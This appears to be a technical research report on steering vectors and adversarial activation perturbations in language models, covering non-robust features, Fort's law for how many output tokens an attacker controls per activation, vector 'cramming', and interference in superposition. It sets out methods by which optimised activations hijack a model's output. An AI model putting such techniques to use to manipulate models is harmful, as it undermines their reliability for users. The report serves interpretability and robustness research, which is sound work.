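A person can confirm that an attacked picture still shows a dog, but nobody can tell by looking at an activation whether it has changed much. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering methods also lack a common scale. Panickssery and colleagues equalise the lengths of their vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although activations are longer in later layers. Turner and colleagues keep whatever length results from subtracting one activation from another. Inference-time intervention scales each vector by the standard deviation of natural activations along its direction.

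Scaling perturbations by natural variation removes the distinction between robust and non-robust features, even though it seems the most principled choice. If a perturbation can shift each projection by at most $\varepsilon$ times its own standard deviation, the correlation falls from $\rho$ to $\rho - \varepsilon$ in every direction, and the examples with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 10$ become equally robust. Whether a feature inside a model is non-robust therefore depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured.

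Euclidean length in turn depends on the coordinates. In a simple network, an engineer could multiply one activation coordinate by 20 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 20. The network would compute the same function, but a feature along that coordinate would go from $\sigma = 0.5$ to $\sigma = 10$, and its threshold from 0.4 to 8. Yao and colleagues show that standard attention allows this kind of rewriting for its query and key vectors, whose comparison determines which tokens it draws on. The residual stream's coordinates are less arbitrary, because transformer layers rescale the stream by its overall size before using it, so stretching one coordinate would usually change the output. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the point to angles, which also depend on the coordinates, so a cosine of 0.1 between two vectors can change when the same network is written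 in different coordinates.

The behaviour $b$ is also a weaker standard than an image label because it comes from the model itself, while people assign image labels without reference to the network. If the later layers were exactly linear, the search would find the vector $g$ of rates at which the output score changes with each coordinate. The projection $h \cdot g$ would then equal the score up to a constant, so it would predict the model's behaviour perfectly even if the score had nothing to do with the text. An informative test needs a label from outside the model, such as whether the prompt's source document continues with code.

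Any grid of pixel values is a possible input to an image classifier, but Mishra and colleagues proved that a perturbed activation almost surely matches no prompt. Natural data therefore don't determine how a feature should behave at $h + \delta$. Restricting $f$ to a projection defines it everywhere, but the model's later layers are nonlinear and may respond in ways that no projection captures.

The relabelling experiments could give one classifier's perturbed images to a new classifier because both take pixels as input. Two language models do not share activation coordinates in this way, so researchers cannot simply give one model's perturbed activations to a new model. A rough substitute is to train a linear classifier to tell natural activations $h$ from shifted ones $h + v$, and then test whether it also separates natural activations by the outside label. It should do so if $v$ moves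 activations along a pattern that predicts the label, but not if $v$ is unrelated to natural variation in the label.

### Prediction, effect and route

Even a well-chosen label settles only whether a direction is informative. Three questions bear on whether it is part of the model's ordinary computation:

- Does the projection on the direction predict the behaviour on natural activations?
- Does changing the projection change the behaviour?
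- Does the change act through the later components that produce the behaviour on natural inputs?

| Predicts the behaviour | Changes the behaviour | Acts by the ordinary route | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Used feature, which may be robust or non-robust |
| Yes | No | Does not apply | Inert correlate |
| No | Yes | No | Artefact |
| Yes | Yes | No | Mixed case: a real correlation, but the perturbation works by other means |

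*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives similar conditions for calling an internal state a representation. The state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so in that respect the map is an inert correlate. Someone could also use the map to soak up spilled milk, an effect unrelated to the streets it shows. A steering vector might likewise have an effect unrelated to the information that natural activations carry along its direction.

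Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable at that layer. If adding a vector makes the model refuse, the intervention is sufficient for refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the model ordinarily refuses that way, since several pathways may each be sufficient. To show that a component was necessary for a particular refusal, researchers must ask what would have happened without it, which requires assumptions about what else stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established.

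By the same reasoning, they call a successful steering vector only a control handle. This doesn't support the rival account, because a control handle whose mechanism is unknown could still be a feature the model uses.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that tests of prediction and tests of effect can give different results. Nadaf tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. For each task, the steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. Nadaf also applied each model's final scoring step to its intermediate activations, a method known as the logit lens, to see whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked on more than 10% of examples while the logit lens found the answer in no more than 10% at any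 layer. The reverse happened in three. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and no decoder that Nadaf tried did so in the other five.

These five cases are weaker evidence for a concept-free route than they seem. Failing to decode the answer from the vector does not show that the vector lacks an ordinary role, because it may instead carry an instruction such as "give the antonym", as Nadaf interprets it. The vector is also a difference of means, so natural prompts with and without worked examples must differ along it on average.

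A successful search can also mislead. Suppose an optimised unit vector is $0.1c + 0.995n$, where $c$ is the wide direction from the earlier example ($\rho = 0.8$, $\sigma = 10$) and $n$ is a perpendicular direction with $\sigma = 0.5$ that has no relation to the behaviour. Natural activations vary so much more along $c$ that the projection on the whole vector still has a correlation of 0.72 with the behaviour, although 99% of the vector's squared length lies along $n$. If the later layers respond mainly to $n$, the perturbation is an artefact that passes the prediction test. Goh constructed a similar mixture of a robust feature and a useless one for images. Researchers can guard against such artefacts by removing the known concept direction from the vector and checking whether the remainder still predicts and produces the behaviour.

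The answers are also a matter of degree. Suppose each unit of movement along a direction raises the score for code by 2, so a perturbation of length 5 adds 10. If natural activations vary along that direction with $\sigma = 0.5$, this variation typically moves the score by about 1, which is noticeable. If $\sigma = 0.01$, it moves the score by about 0.02, and the direction is close to being a dormant pathway. Steering gives the same result in both cases, so only measurements on natural activations can distinguish them.

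### Predictive by-products

So far "artefact" has meant an effect with no predictive counterpart in natural data. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, uses the word for a third category besides signal and noise, something predictive that the processing method has introduced. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a light source is, yet much of its appearance comes from the lens. When a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump (the Gibbs phenomenon). The overshoot accurately marks the jump's position but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner also gives a personal example of a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a visual migraine, which was a perfect sign of being there but not a property of the forest.

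A language model could easily contain by-products that predict something about the input without describing it. For example, if a request for code makes a few coordinates very large, the rescaling step in the next layer shrinks all the others. The shrinkage then predicts code, and later layers might learn to rely on it. Someone who shrank the other coordinates directly could then make the model write code even though no earlier layer represented a request for it.

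Buckner suggests testing for artefacts by intervention, since treating the migraine would not change the forest. Inside a model, a perturbation at one layer cannot change the earlier layers that produced the by-product, but it can show whether later layers depend on it. That dependence is what matters for the dispute over optimised perturbations. If a by-product predicts what the text calls for and later layers rely on it, it fits the definition of a useful feature whatever its origin, and it is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it.

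Buckner also argues that whether something counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. A reliable by-product may serve as well as the request itself for a monitor that has to detect code-writing, but it would be misleading as evidence of which concepts the model represents. Buckner's other proposed check is to see whether a feature recurs under several methods. This is difficult because one must know which design choices could have produced the feature to vary the right ones.

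### What each explanation predicts

As with images, perturbations that exploit predictive patterns should transfer to separately trained models, while adversarial bugs mostly should not. To test this with activations, a researcher must first fit a map between the two models' coordinates, and a poor map could make a real feature look like an artefact. Testing transfer between prompts within one model needs no map but is less informative, because every prompt runs through the same accidental weights.

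A large effect from a short vector fits every candidate explanation, so sensitivity is informative only alongside measurements of natural variation along the vector.

The number of different vectors that produce a behaviour is harder to interpret. If the output score were a linear function of the activations, with gradient $g$, only a vector's component along $g$ would affect the score. Suppose a search allows vectors ten times longer than the shortest one that works. A vector of that length works if its component along $g$ is a tenth of its length. If two such vectors are perpendicular apart from their components along $g$, their cosine similarity is 0.01. Many nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore work through the same mechanism.

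Venkatesh and Kurapath compared contrastive vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosines between them ranged from $-0.54$ to $0.32$, yet steering with either vector produced text with similar measured traits. The traits would also be similar if neither vector changed them much, so this kind of comparison is informative only if we also know the size of each vector's effect.

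The pathway gives the clearest contrast because it concerns the computation itself. In the table, "linear sensitivity" means sensitivity without a useful feature behind it. "Other seeds" means models trained from different random starting weights, with a good map between the models' coordinates.

| Explanation | Transfer | Sensitivity | Multiplicity of vectors | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature | Works on other prompts and other seeds | Large effect; small natural variation that predicts what the text calls for | Vectors may look different, but their active parts are predictive | Same later components as natural inputs |
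| Linear sensitivity | Works on prompts with similar rates of change; mostly fails on other seeds | Effect roughly proportional to length; the active part predicts nothing about the text | Very many vectors, all with a common component along $g$ | Many small changes, with no need to follow the ordinary route |
| Interference | Works on other prompts; works on other seeds only if the same features overlap | Effect depends on the sum of many overlaps, and may stay small until the sum is large | Many combinations of unrelated features | Unusual origin, then the ordinary route from the behaviour's readout onwards |
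| Dormant pathway | Works on prompts where the connection is available; fails on other seeds | Large effect; almost no natural variation | Depends on how many such connections exist | Bypasses components that natural inputs use |

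## Theory: how large effects arise from many dimensions alone

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used linear sensitivity to explain adversarial images, and the same arithmetic applies to activations. The argument requires no assumptions about features, but it overlaps a good deal with the non-robust features account.

### The linear argument

Suppose that a later part of a model computes a score, perhaps for code, as the dot product of the activation $h$ with a fixed vector of weights $w$. Call $w$ a readout. Adding a perturbation $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$, whatever $h$ is. Among perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, the one that points along $w$ changes it most:

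$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = \varepsilon} w\cdot v = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert.$$

A random perturbation of the same length changes the score far less. Its squared length, $\varepsilon^2$, is on average spread evenly across all $d$ dimensions, so its squared component along $w$ averages $\varepsilon^2/d$. The typical change in the score is therefore $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt d$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the best perturbation has 64 times the effect of a typical random one.

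*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers have this $\sqrt d$ gap. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if an attacker can move only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the shortest perturbation that works is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. An attacker with 64 random dimensions out of 4,096 therefore needs a perturbation only about 8 times as long, so a search restricted to a small part of the space can still be fairly strong.

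Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit on each coordinate instead of on total length. If every coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is $v_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \varepsilon\,\bar w\,d,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average magnitude of a weight. Random signs typically give $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. With 4,096 coordinates, the ratio is 64 if all the weights have the same magnitude and about 51 if they follow a normal distribution. The change grows in proportion to $d$, although no coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

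Neural networks are not linear, but many of their components are nearly linear because designers choose components that are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of this near-linearity by moving each image a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. For a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images after the same step.

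One step can succeed even if the network isn't linear along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of the network's linear pieces, more than random paths do. The formula is therefore only approximate, though it could be roughly right if the slope changes little from piece to piece. Aggregation does matter in language models. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), small changes across thousands of directions affect the next-token probabilities more than completely randomising a few prediction-relevant directions.

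### Whether dimension is enough

The natural signal may also grow with dimension. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if $w\cdot v$ and $w\cdot h$ both grow in proportion to $d$, the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the signal. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each set. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and their adversarial perturbations were equally visible.

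The size of the perturbation's effect relative to the natural signal $w\cdot h$ depends on how the signal's contributions add up across dimensions. In enlarged images, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and contribute to the score with the same sign, so $w\cdot h$ grows as fast as the perturbation's effect. If the contributions have unrelated signs, $w\cdot h$ grows only with $\sqrt d$, and the perturbation's effect grows faster.

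Extra dimensions have a different effect when each carries a separate clue. In the earlier noisy-pixel example, the sum of the pixels predicts the label with strength $\eta\sqrt d$, where $\eta$ is the signal in each pixel. A strength of 1.1 requires $\eta \approx 0.16$ with 49 pixels but only 0.02 with 3,072. More dimensions therefore make very faint clues worth learning, and an attacker can reverse a faint clue with a small change. In this case, the linear account and the non-robust-features account describe the same thing.

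Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained classifier puts nearly all its weight on the right half. Moving an image along the weight vector $w$ turns that half grey and then the opposite colour, so a person would agree with the changed label.

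Their own explanation concerns the angle between $w$ and the contrastive direction, the line joining the two class means. Tilting $w$ away from that line, towards a direction in which the data barely vary, brings the decision boundary close to the data but hardly changes how the classifier labels them. In one of their calculations, the variance along the new direction is a millionth of the variance along the old one, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the classifications.

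Some tilting of the decision boundary lowers the error rate, because the low-variance direction carries information about the class. An attack along that direction exploits a non-robust feature. Further tilting doesn't lower the error rate, and attacks that depend on this excess tilt are artefacts. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) produced the excess tilt. Either kind of tilt would produce a low cosine between an optimised vector and a contrastive one.

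### Fort's count of dimensions

Fort turned the argument from dimension into a prediction about language models. The hypothesis is that an attacker can fix an amount of output proportional to the amount of input under the attacker's control:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker can change, and $f$ is the fraction of each activation's coordinates the attacker can use. The same perturbation must work for $n$ different contexts, each with its own target text. $t_{\max}$ is the target length, in tokens, at which half of the attacks succeed. The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one token's activation can control.

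Fort then counts bits to predict $\kappa$. An activation has $d$ coordinates of $p$ bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If controlling one bit of output takes $\chi$ bits of input, then

$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}.$$

Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. Pythia-70M, the smallest open Pythia model tested, has $d = 512$, $p = 16$ and $V = 50{,}304$, so $dp = 8{,}192$ and $\log_2 V \approx 15.6$. If every input bit controlled an output bit, an attacker could fix about 524 tokens by changing one activation. Fort measured 24.2, which gives $\chi = 8{,}192/(24.2\times 15.6) \approx 21.7$. By the first formula, an attacker who controls half the coordinates of four activations should be able to fix about 48 tokens in a single context.

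Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using random tokens as targets. The search changed activations just after the model converted tokens into vectors.

| Model | $d$ | Output tokens per activation, $\kappa$ | Coordinates per output token, $d/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
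| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |

Fort gives the range of $d/\kappa$ for the Pythia family as roughly 16 to 25 and treats this narrow range as support for the theory. The range across all eight models is wider, about 15 to 48. Three of the eight models have 2,048 coordinates, yet their multipliers differ by a factor of three. The theory fits the other variables better. Fort varied $a$, $f$ and $n$ in twelve combinations on Pythia-1.4B, and the results followed the predicted line.

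Using Pythia-70M, Fort also compared activation attacks with replacing input tokens. Controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens, or 8.3 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 21.7 for activ ​ation attacks. These differ by a factor of 2.6, although an activation has over 500 times as many bits as a token. The token search was greedy, choosing one replacement at a time, so a better search might widen the gap.

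These experiments don't limit the length of the perturbation, so they measure how much information an attacker can send through an activation rather than the effect of a small perturbation.

### Later measurements of capacity

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like Fort's. They placed a trainable vector before a text and optimised it until the frozen model could reproduce the text. For random words, one vector could hold 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 70 and 128. In Pythia-160M it held 65, well above Fort's 36.

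Adding vectors raised the capacity almost in proportion, as the theory predicts. But capacity also differed between Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors both have 2,048 coordinates. The Llama model held 316 tokens of random words, roughly 16% of the upper limit of about 1,900 tokens calculated by counting bits. The Pythia model reached roughly 7% of its limit of about 2,100. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's training affects how much of the limit it can use.

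A more direct test holds $d$ fixed and changes the rest of the model. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly retrained each one to compensate for the missing layers, and measured how much book text a single vector could reproduce exactly. For Qwen3-8B, the count was 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The count usually rose with depth, but for SmolLM2-1.7B it fell from 455 tokens with eight layers to 335 with all 24.

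The evidence therefore partly supports Fort's law. Control grows roughly in proportion to the number of vectors an attacker has, but the amount per vector depends heavily on the network that processes it. The number of dimensions sets an upper limit, and the measured models fall well below it.

### The used and unused parts of a readout

The best perturbation in the linear argument points along $w$, the same vector the model applies to natural activations. The perturbation is therefore an artefact only to the extent that $w$ gives weight to directions in which natural activations don't vary, or vary in ways unrelated to the appropriate output for the text.

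A toy case, original to this report, shows how a trained model could retain such weight. Suppose that natural activations fill only 100 of 4,096 dimensions, so that each is a combination of the same 100 perpendicular directions. The readout $w$ starts as a random vector of length 1, and gradient descent trains it. Write $w = w_{\mathrm{in}} + w_{\mathrm{out}}$, where $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ lies within the 100 dimensions and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is perpendicular to them. For any loss $L$ that depends on the score,

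$$\frac{\partial L(w\cdot h)}{\partial w} = L'(w\cdot h)\,h.$$

Each update is a multiple of a natural activation, so it lies within the 100 dimensions and leaves $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ unchanged. At the start, the expected squared length of $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is $3{,}996/4{,}096 \approx 0.976$, so its length is about 0.988, while the length of $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ is only about 0.156.

No natural activation varies along $w_{\mathrm{out}}$, but a push of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction changes the score by $0.988\,\varepsilon$ after any amount of training, which makes the direction a dormant pathway.

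An unrestricted search would find a perturbation that lies partly inside and partly outside the natural dimensions. The outside part makes up 49% of the best perturbation's squared length if training has increased the length of $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ to 1, and 10% if the length has reached 3. In both cases the whole vector would pass a test of prediction, like the earlier mixture of a concept direction and an unrelated one. Researchers could separate the two parts by projecting the vector onto the dimensions that natural activations fill, then test each part alone.

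Real activations probably vary at least slightly in most directions. With a squared-error loss and independent directions, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a weight by $1 - r s^2$, where $r$ is the step size and $s^2$ is the mean squared activation along that direction. If $r = 0.01$ and $s^2 = 1$, a thousand steps remove practically all of the initial error. They remove only 0.1% of it if $s^2 = 0.0001$, and removing 95% then takes about three million steps. Early in training, the weight on a direction with so little variation is still mostly its random initial value. If that variation predicts the target, the direction becomes a non-robust feature much later in training.

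Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - r\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The loss restores whatever useful weight $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ loses, but nothing restores $w_{\mathrm{out}}$, which shrinks by a factor of $(1 - r\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. With $r = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the length of $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ falls from 0.988 to about 0.73 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.05 after 100,000. Dormant pathways of this kind should therefore be weak in models trained for a long time with weight decay.

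### Theorems about data in few dimensions

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for a nonlinear network,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

The network has $m$ hidden neurons. Each $u_i$ stays fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$, and gradient descent trains the vectors $w_i$, whose coordinates start with variance $1/d$. The training data lie in a linear subspace, with $\ell$ dimensions left empty. If $k$ neurons are active on an input $x$ from the subspace, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ the gradient of $N$ at $x$ has a component perpendicular to the data of length at least

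$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With the toy case's dimensions and half the neurons active, this is about 0.49. As in the toy case, the proof uses the fact that training leaves the weights outside the data's subspace at their random starting values.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a short perturbation changes the label, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that one does. A single direction perpendicular to the data can flip the label of every point in the subspace, and only the necessary length differs between points. This theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most ten hidden neurons when 3,996 of 4,096 dimensions are empty. They attribute the condition to their method of proof, but the theorem does not cover networks of realistic width.

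They also prove that weight decay shrinks an upper bound on the perpendicular gradient by the factor $(1 - r\lambda)^T$, and that smaller starting weights reduce the bound too. In an experiment on digit images compressed to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network more robust to attacks perpendicular to the data but hardly changed its robustness to attacks within the data's subspace. The two kinds of vulnerability can therefore vary separately.

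*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that empty dimensions make two-layer networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without affecting their accuracy on natural data. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies Melamed and colleagues' analysis to text classifiers.

Language models depart from these assumptions in ways that could affect the result. The theorems assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which rescales the update for each weight separately. This can move an update out of the data's subspace. For example, if all the data lie along $(2, 1)$, gradient descent moves the weights only along that line. An update that keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries moves them along $(1, 1)$, which is partly outside that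 line.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found a matching difference in trained networks. On seven datasets, networks trained with Adam were about as accurate as those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, but less robust. Noise in the lowest image frequencies harmed both about equally, while noise in higher frequencies, which contribute little to accuracy, harmed the Adam-trained networks more. Training a language model may therefore add weight in unused directions as well as leaving the initial weight there.

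The toy case also keeps the natural dimensions fixed. In a deep model, the earlier layers change during training, so the activations that reach a later layer shift. That layer might learn to read a direction that natural activations later no longer occupy, which would leave a dormant pathway that was learned. Natural activations may also lie on a curved surface, a case Melamed and colleagues leave open.

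Melamed and colleagues report that 216 components capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions. Many non-robust features may lie in the remaining low-variance directions.

### Which vectors work and why the text makes sense

Counting dimensions gives a rough limit on how much output an attacker can control, but it does not identify the vectors that give this control. The linear formula identifies one such vector, $w$, but $w$ comes from training, and the dispute is about what training encodes in it.

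The count also doesn't distinguish between strings of tokens, but the vectors that started the puzzle produce recognisable behaviour such as writing Python. Random leftovers in the final readout don't explain this well. Suppose each vocabulary token has its own readout, with an independent leftover like the one in the toy case. A push of length 1 along one leftover raises that token's score by 0.988 and changes each other score by only about 0.016, up or down. A search could combine the leftovers of 100 tokens common in code, but a push of the same length would then raise each of their scores by only about 0.1. The push would also favour the same tokens at every position, whereas a program needs different tokens in a particular order. The layers that learned to write code must supply that order, so a vector that elicits a working program probably engages them somewhere, though it could still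 reach them through a dormant pathway.

A vector may need to control only a small part of the output to make a model write something sensible. Kuratov and colleagues found that the text a vector can make a model reproduce is limited by how many bits of surprise the vector can remove, not by the text's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector removed about 4,900 bits from book text and 4,500 from random words, although the book text could be twice as long. The vector needs to supply only what the model would not have predicted. Once a perturbation has forced the first few tokens of a program, the model may continue in code with little further help. A fluent program is therefore weak evidence that the vector resembles a representation of code.

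Tarasov and colleagues found that a vector optimised for precise control of a model's output can interfere with its ordinary computation. They optimised a vector to make the model reproduce the text of a test question, then placed it before the question without removing the original text. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a test that required the model to generate its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. When the researchers blocked attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers, HellaSwag accuracy recovered but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector contained enough information to specify every token, but not in a form that helped the model answer questions about the text.

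## Controlled models: interference between features that share dimensions

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. These overlaps should determine which perturbations give a false reading, a more specific prediction than the number of dimensions alone allows. Researchers can test this directly in small artificial networks, where they know every feature and choose the number of dimensions.

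### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ has length 1 and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A later part of the network reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product with $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is interference. The sum would be zero if the feature directions were mutually perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a network can represent many extra features with some interference between them.

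On natural inputs, the interference stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose that $d = 4{,}096$ and the "code" direction has an overlap of magnitude $1/64$ with each of 4,096 unrelated features, positive for half and negative for the rest. An ordinary prompt activates 64 of these features at strength 1. Their contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical interference of $\sqrt{64}/64 = 0.125$. The network can remove it by subtracting a threshold of, say, 0.3 and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU unit does.

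Now suppose an attacker activates only the 2,048 features with positive overlap, each at strength 0.05. Each one adds less than 0.001 to the code readout, but together they add $2{,}048 \times 0.05/64 = 1.6$, more than the 1 that code would add at full strength. The threshold fails because all the contributions have the same sign. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, with features in place of coordinates.

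### Toy models with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress $n$ feature values into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so the entries of $W^\top W$ are their overlaps. The row for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$ without superposition, but more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$ with it, and every $\epsilon$ gives an attacker another way to change the readout. The networks represented only the most important features, in perpendicular directions, when many features were active at once. When features were sparse, they represented more features than they had dimensions, for example five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon.

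The researchers then attacked the networks with perturbations up to 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

A short calculation suggests why. Before the ReLU, the best attack of length $\lambda$ on one readout points along that feature's row of $W^\top W$ and changes the readout by $\lambda$ times the row's length. If all $n$ feature directions have length 1, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ sum to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least $n^2/m$. This equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so the squared length of a row averages at least $n/m$, the number of features per dimension. The squared error that an attack can cause before the ReLU therefore grows at least in proportion to that number.

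Unlike the sharp boundary bends that Nakkiran produced with wrong labels, this weakness would remain with more training data, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even when data is unlimited.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first changed the amount of superposition by varying feature sparsity across 30 networks. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then changed robustness by training networks adversarially at the same sparsity levels, and these networks represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Attacks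 on the non-robust network activated many overlapping features at once, while clean inputs activated few.

Neither intervention changes only superposition. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it. Adversarial training made the networks more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

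Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is less direct because nobody has a complete list of its features. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of directions per activation, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also activated more dictionary features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the count rose from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 in earlier stages.

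The non-robust-features account can explain the first result too. Adversarial training should make a classifier drop fragile features, leaving the autoencoder fewer to reconstruct. The second result might occur because an autoencoder activates extra features for any unfamiliar activation. A weaker, one-step attack raised the count in the last stage by only 2%.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

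*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the researchers could predict the attack itself. Each input contains pieces of evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, and a readout $w_c$ gives each class a score, $z_c = w_c\cdot W_e x$. Because the correct class can be recomputed after any perturbation, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

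Suppose the attacker wants to move an input from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

As with a single readout, the best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is parallel to the fixed vector that multiplies $\delta$:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)\rVert}.$$

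In the trained networks, the encoder represented the evidence for each class along nearly the same direction that the readout used. The best attack from source class $s$ to target class $t$ therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s)$, where $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$. If the class directions are all perpendicular, the attack changes the evidence for only the source and target classes.

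With superposition, an attack's effect on other classes depends on how the network has arranged them. Let the source direction be $(1,0)$ and the target direction $(0,1)$, so that $w_t - w_s = (-1,1)$. A third class along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has a dot product of zero with this vector, so the attack doesn't change its evidence. If the third class lies along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the dot product is $-\sqrt2$, and the attack lowers its evidence even more than the source's.

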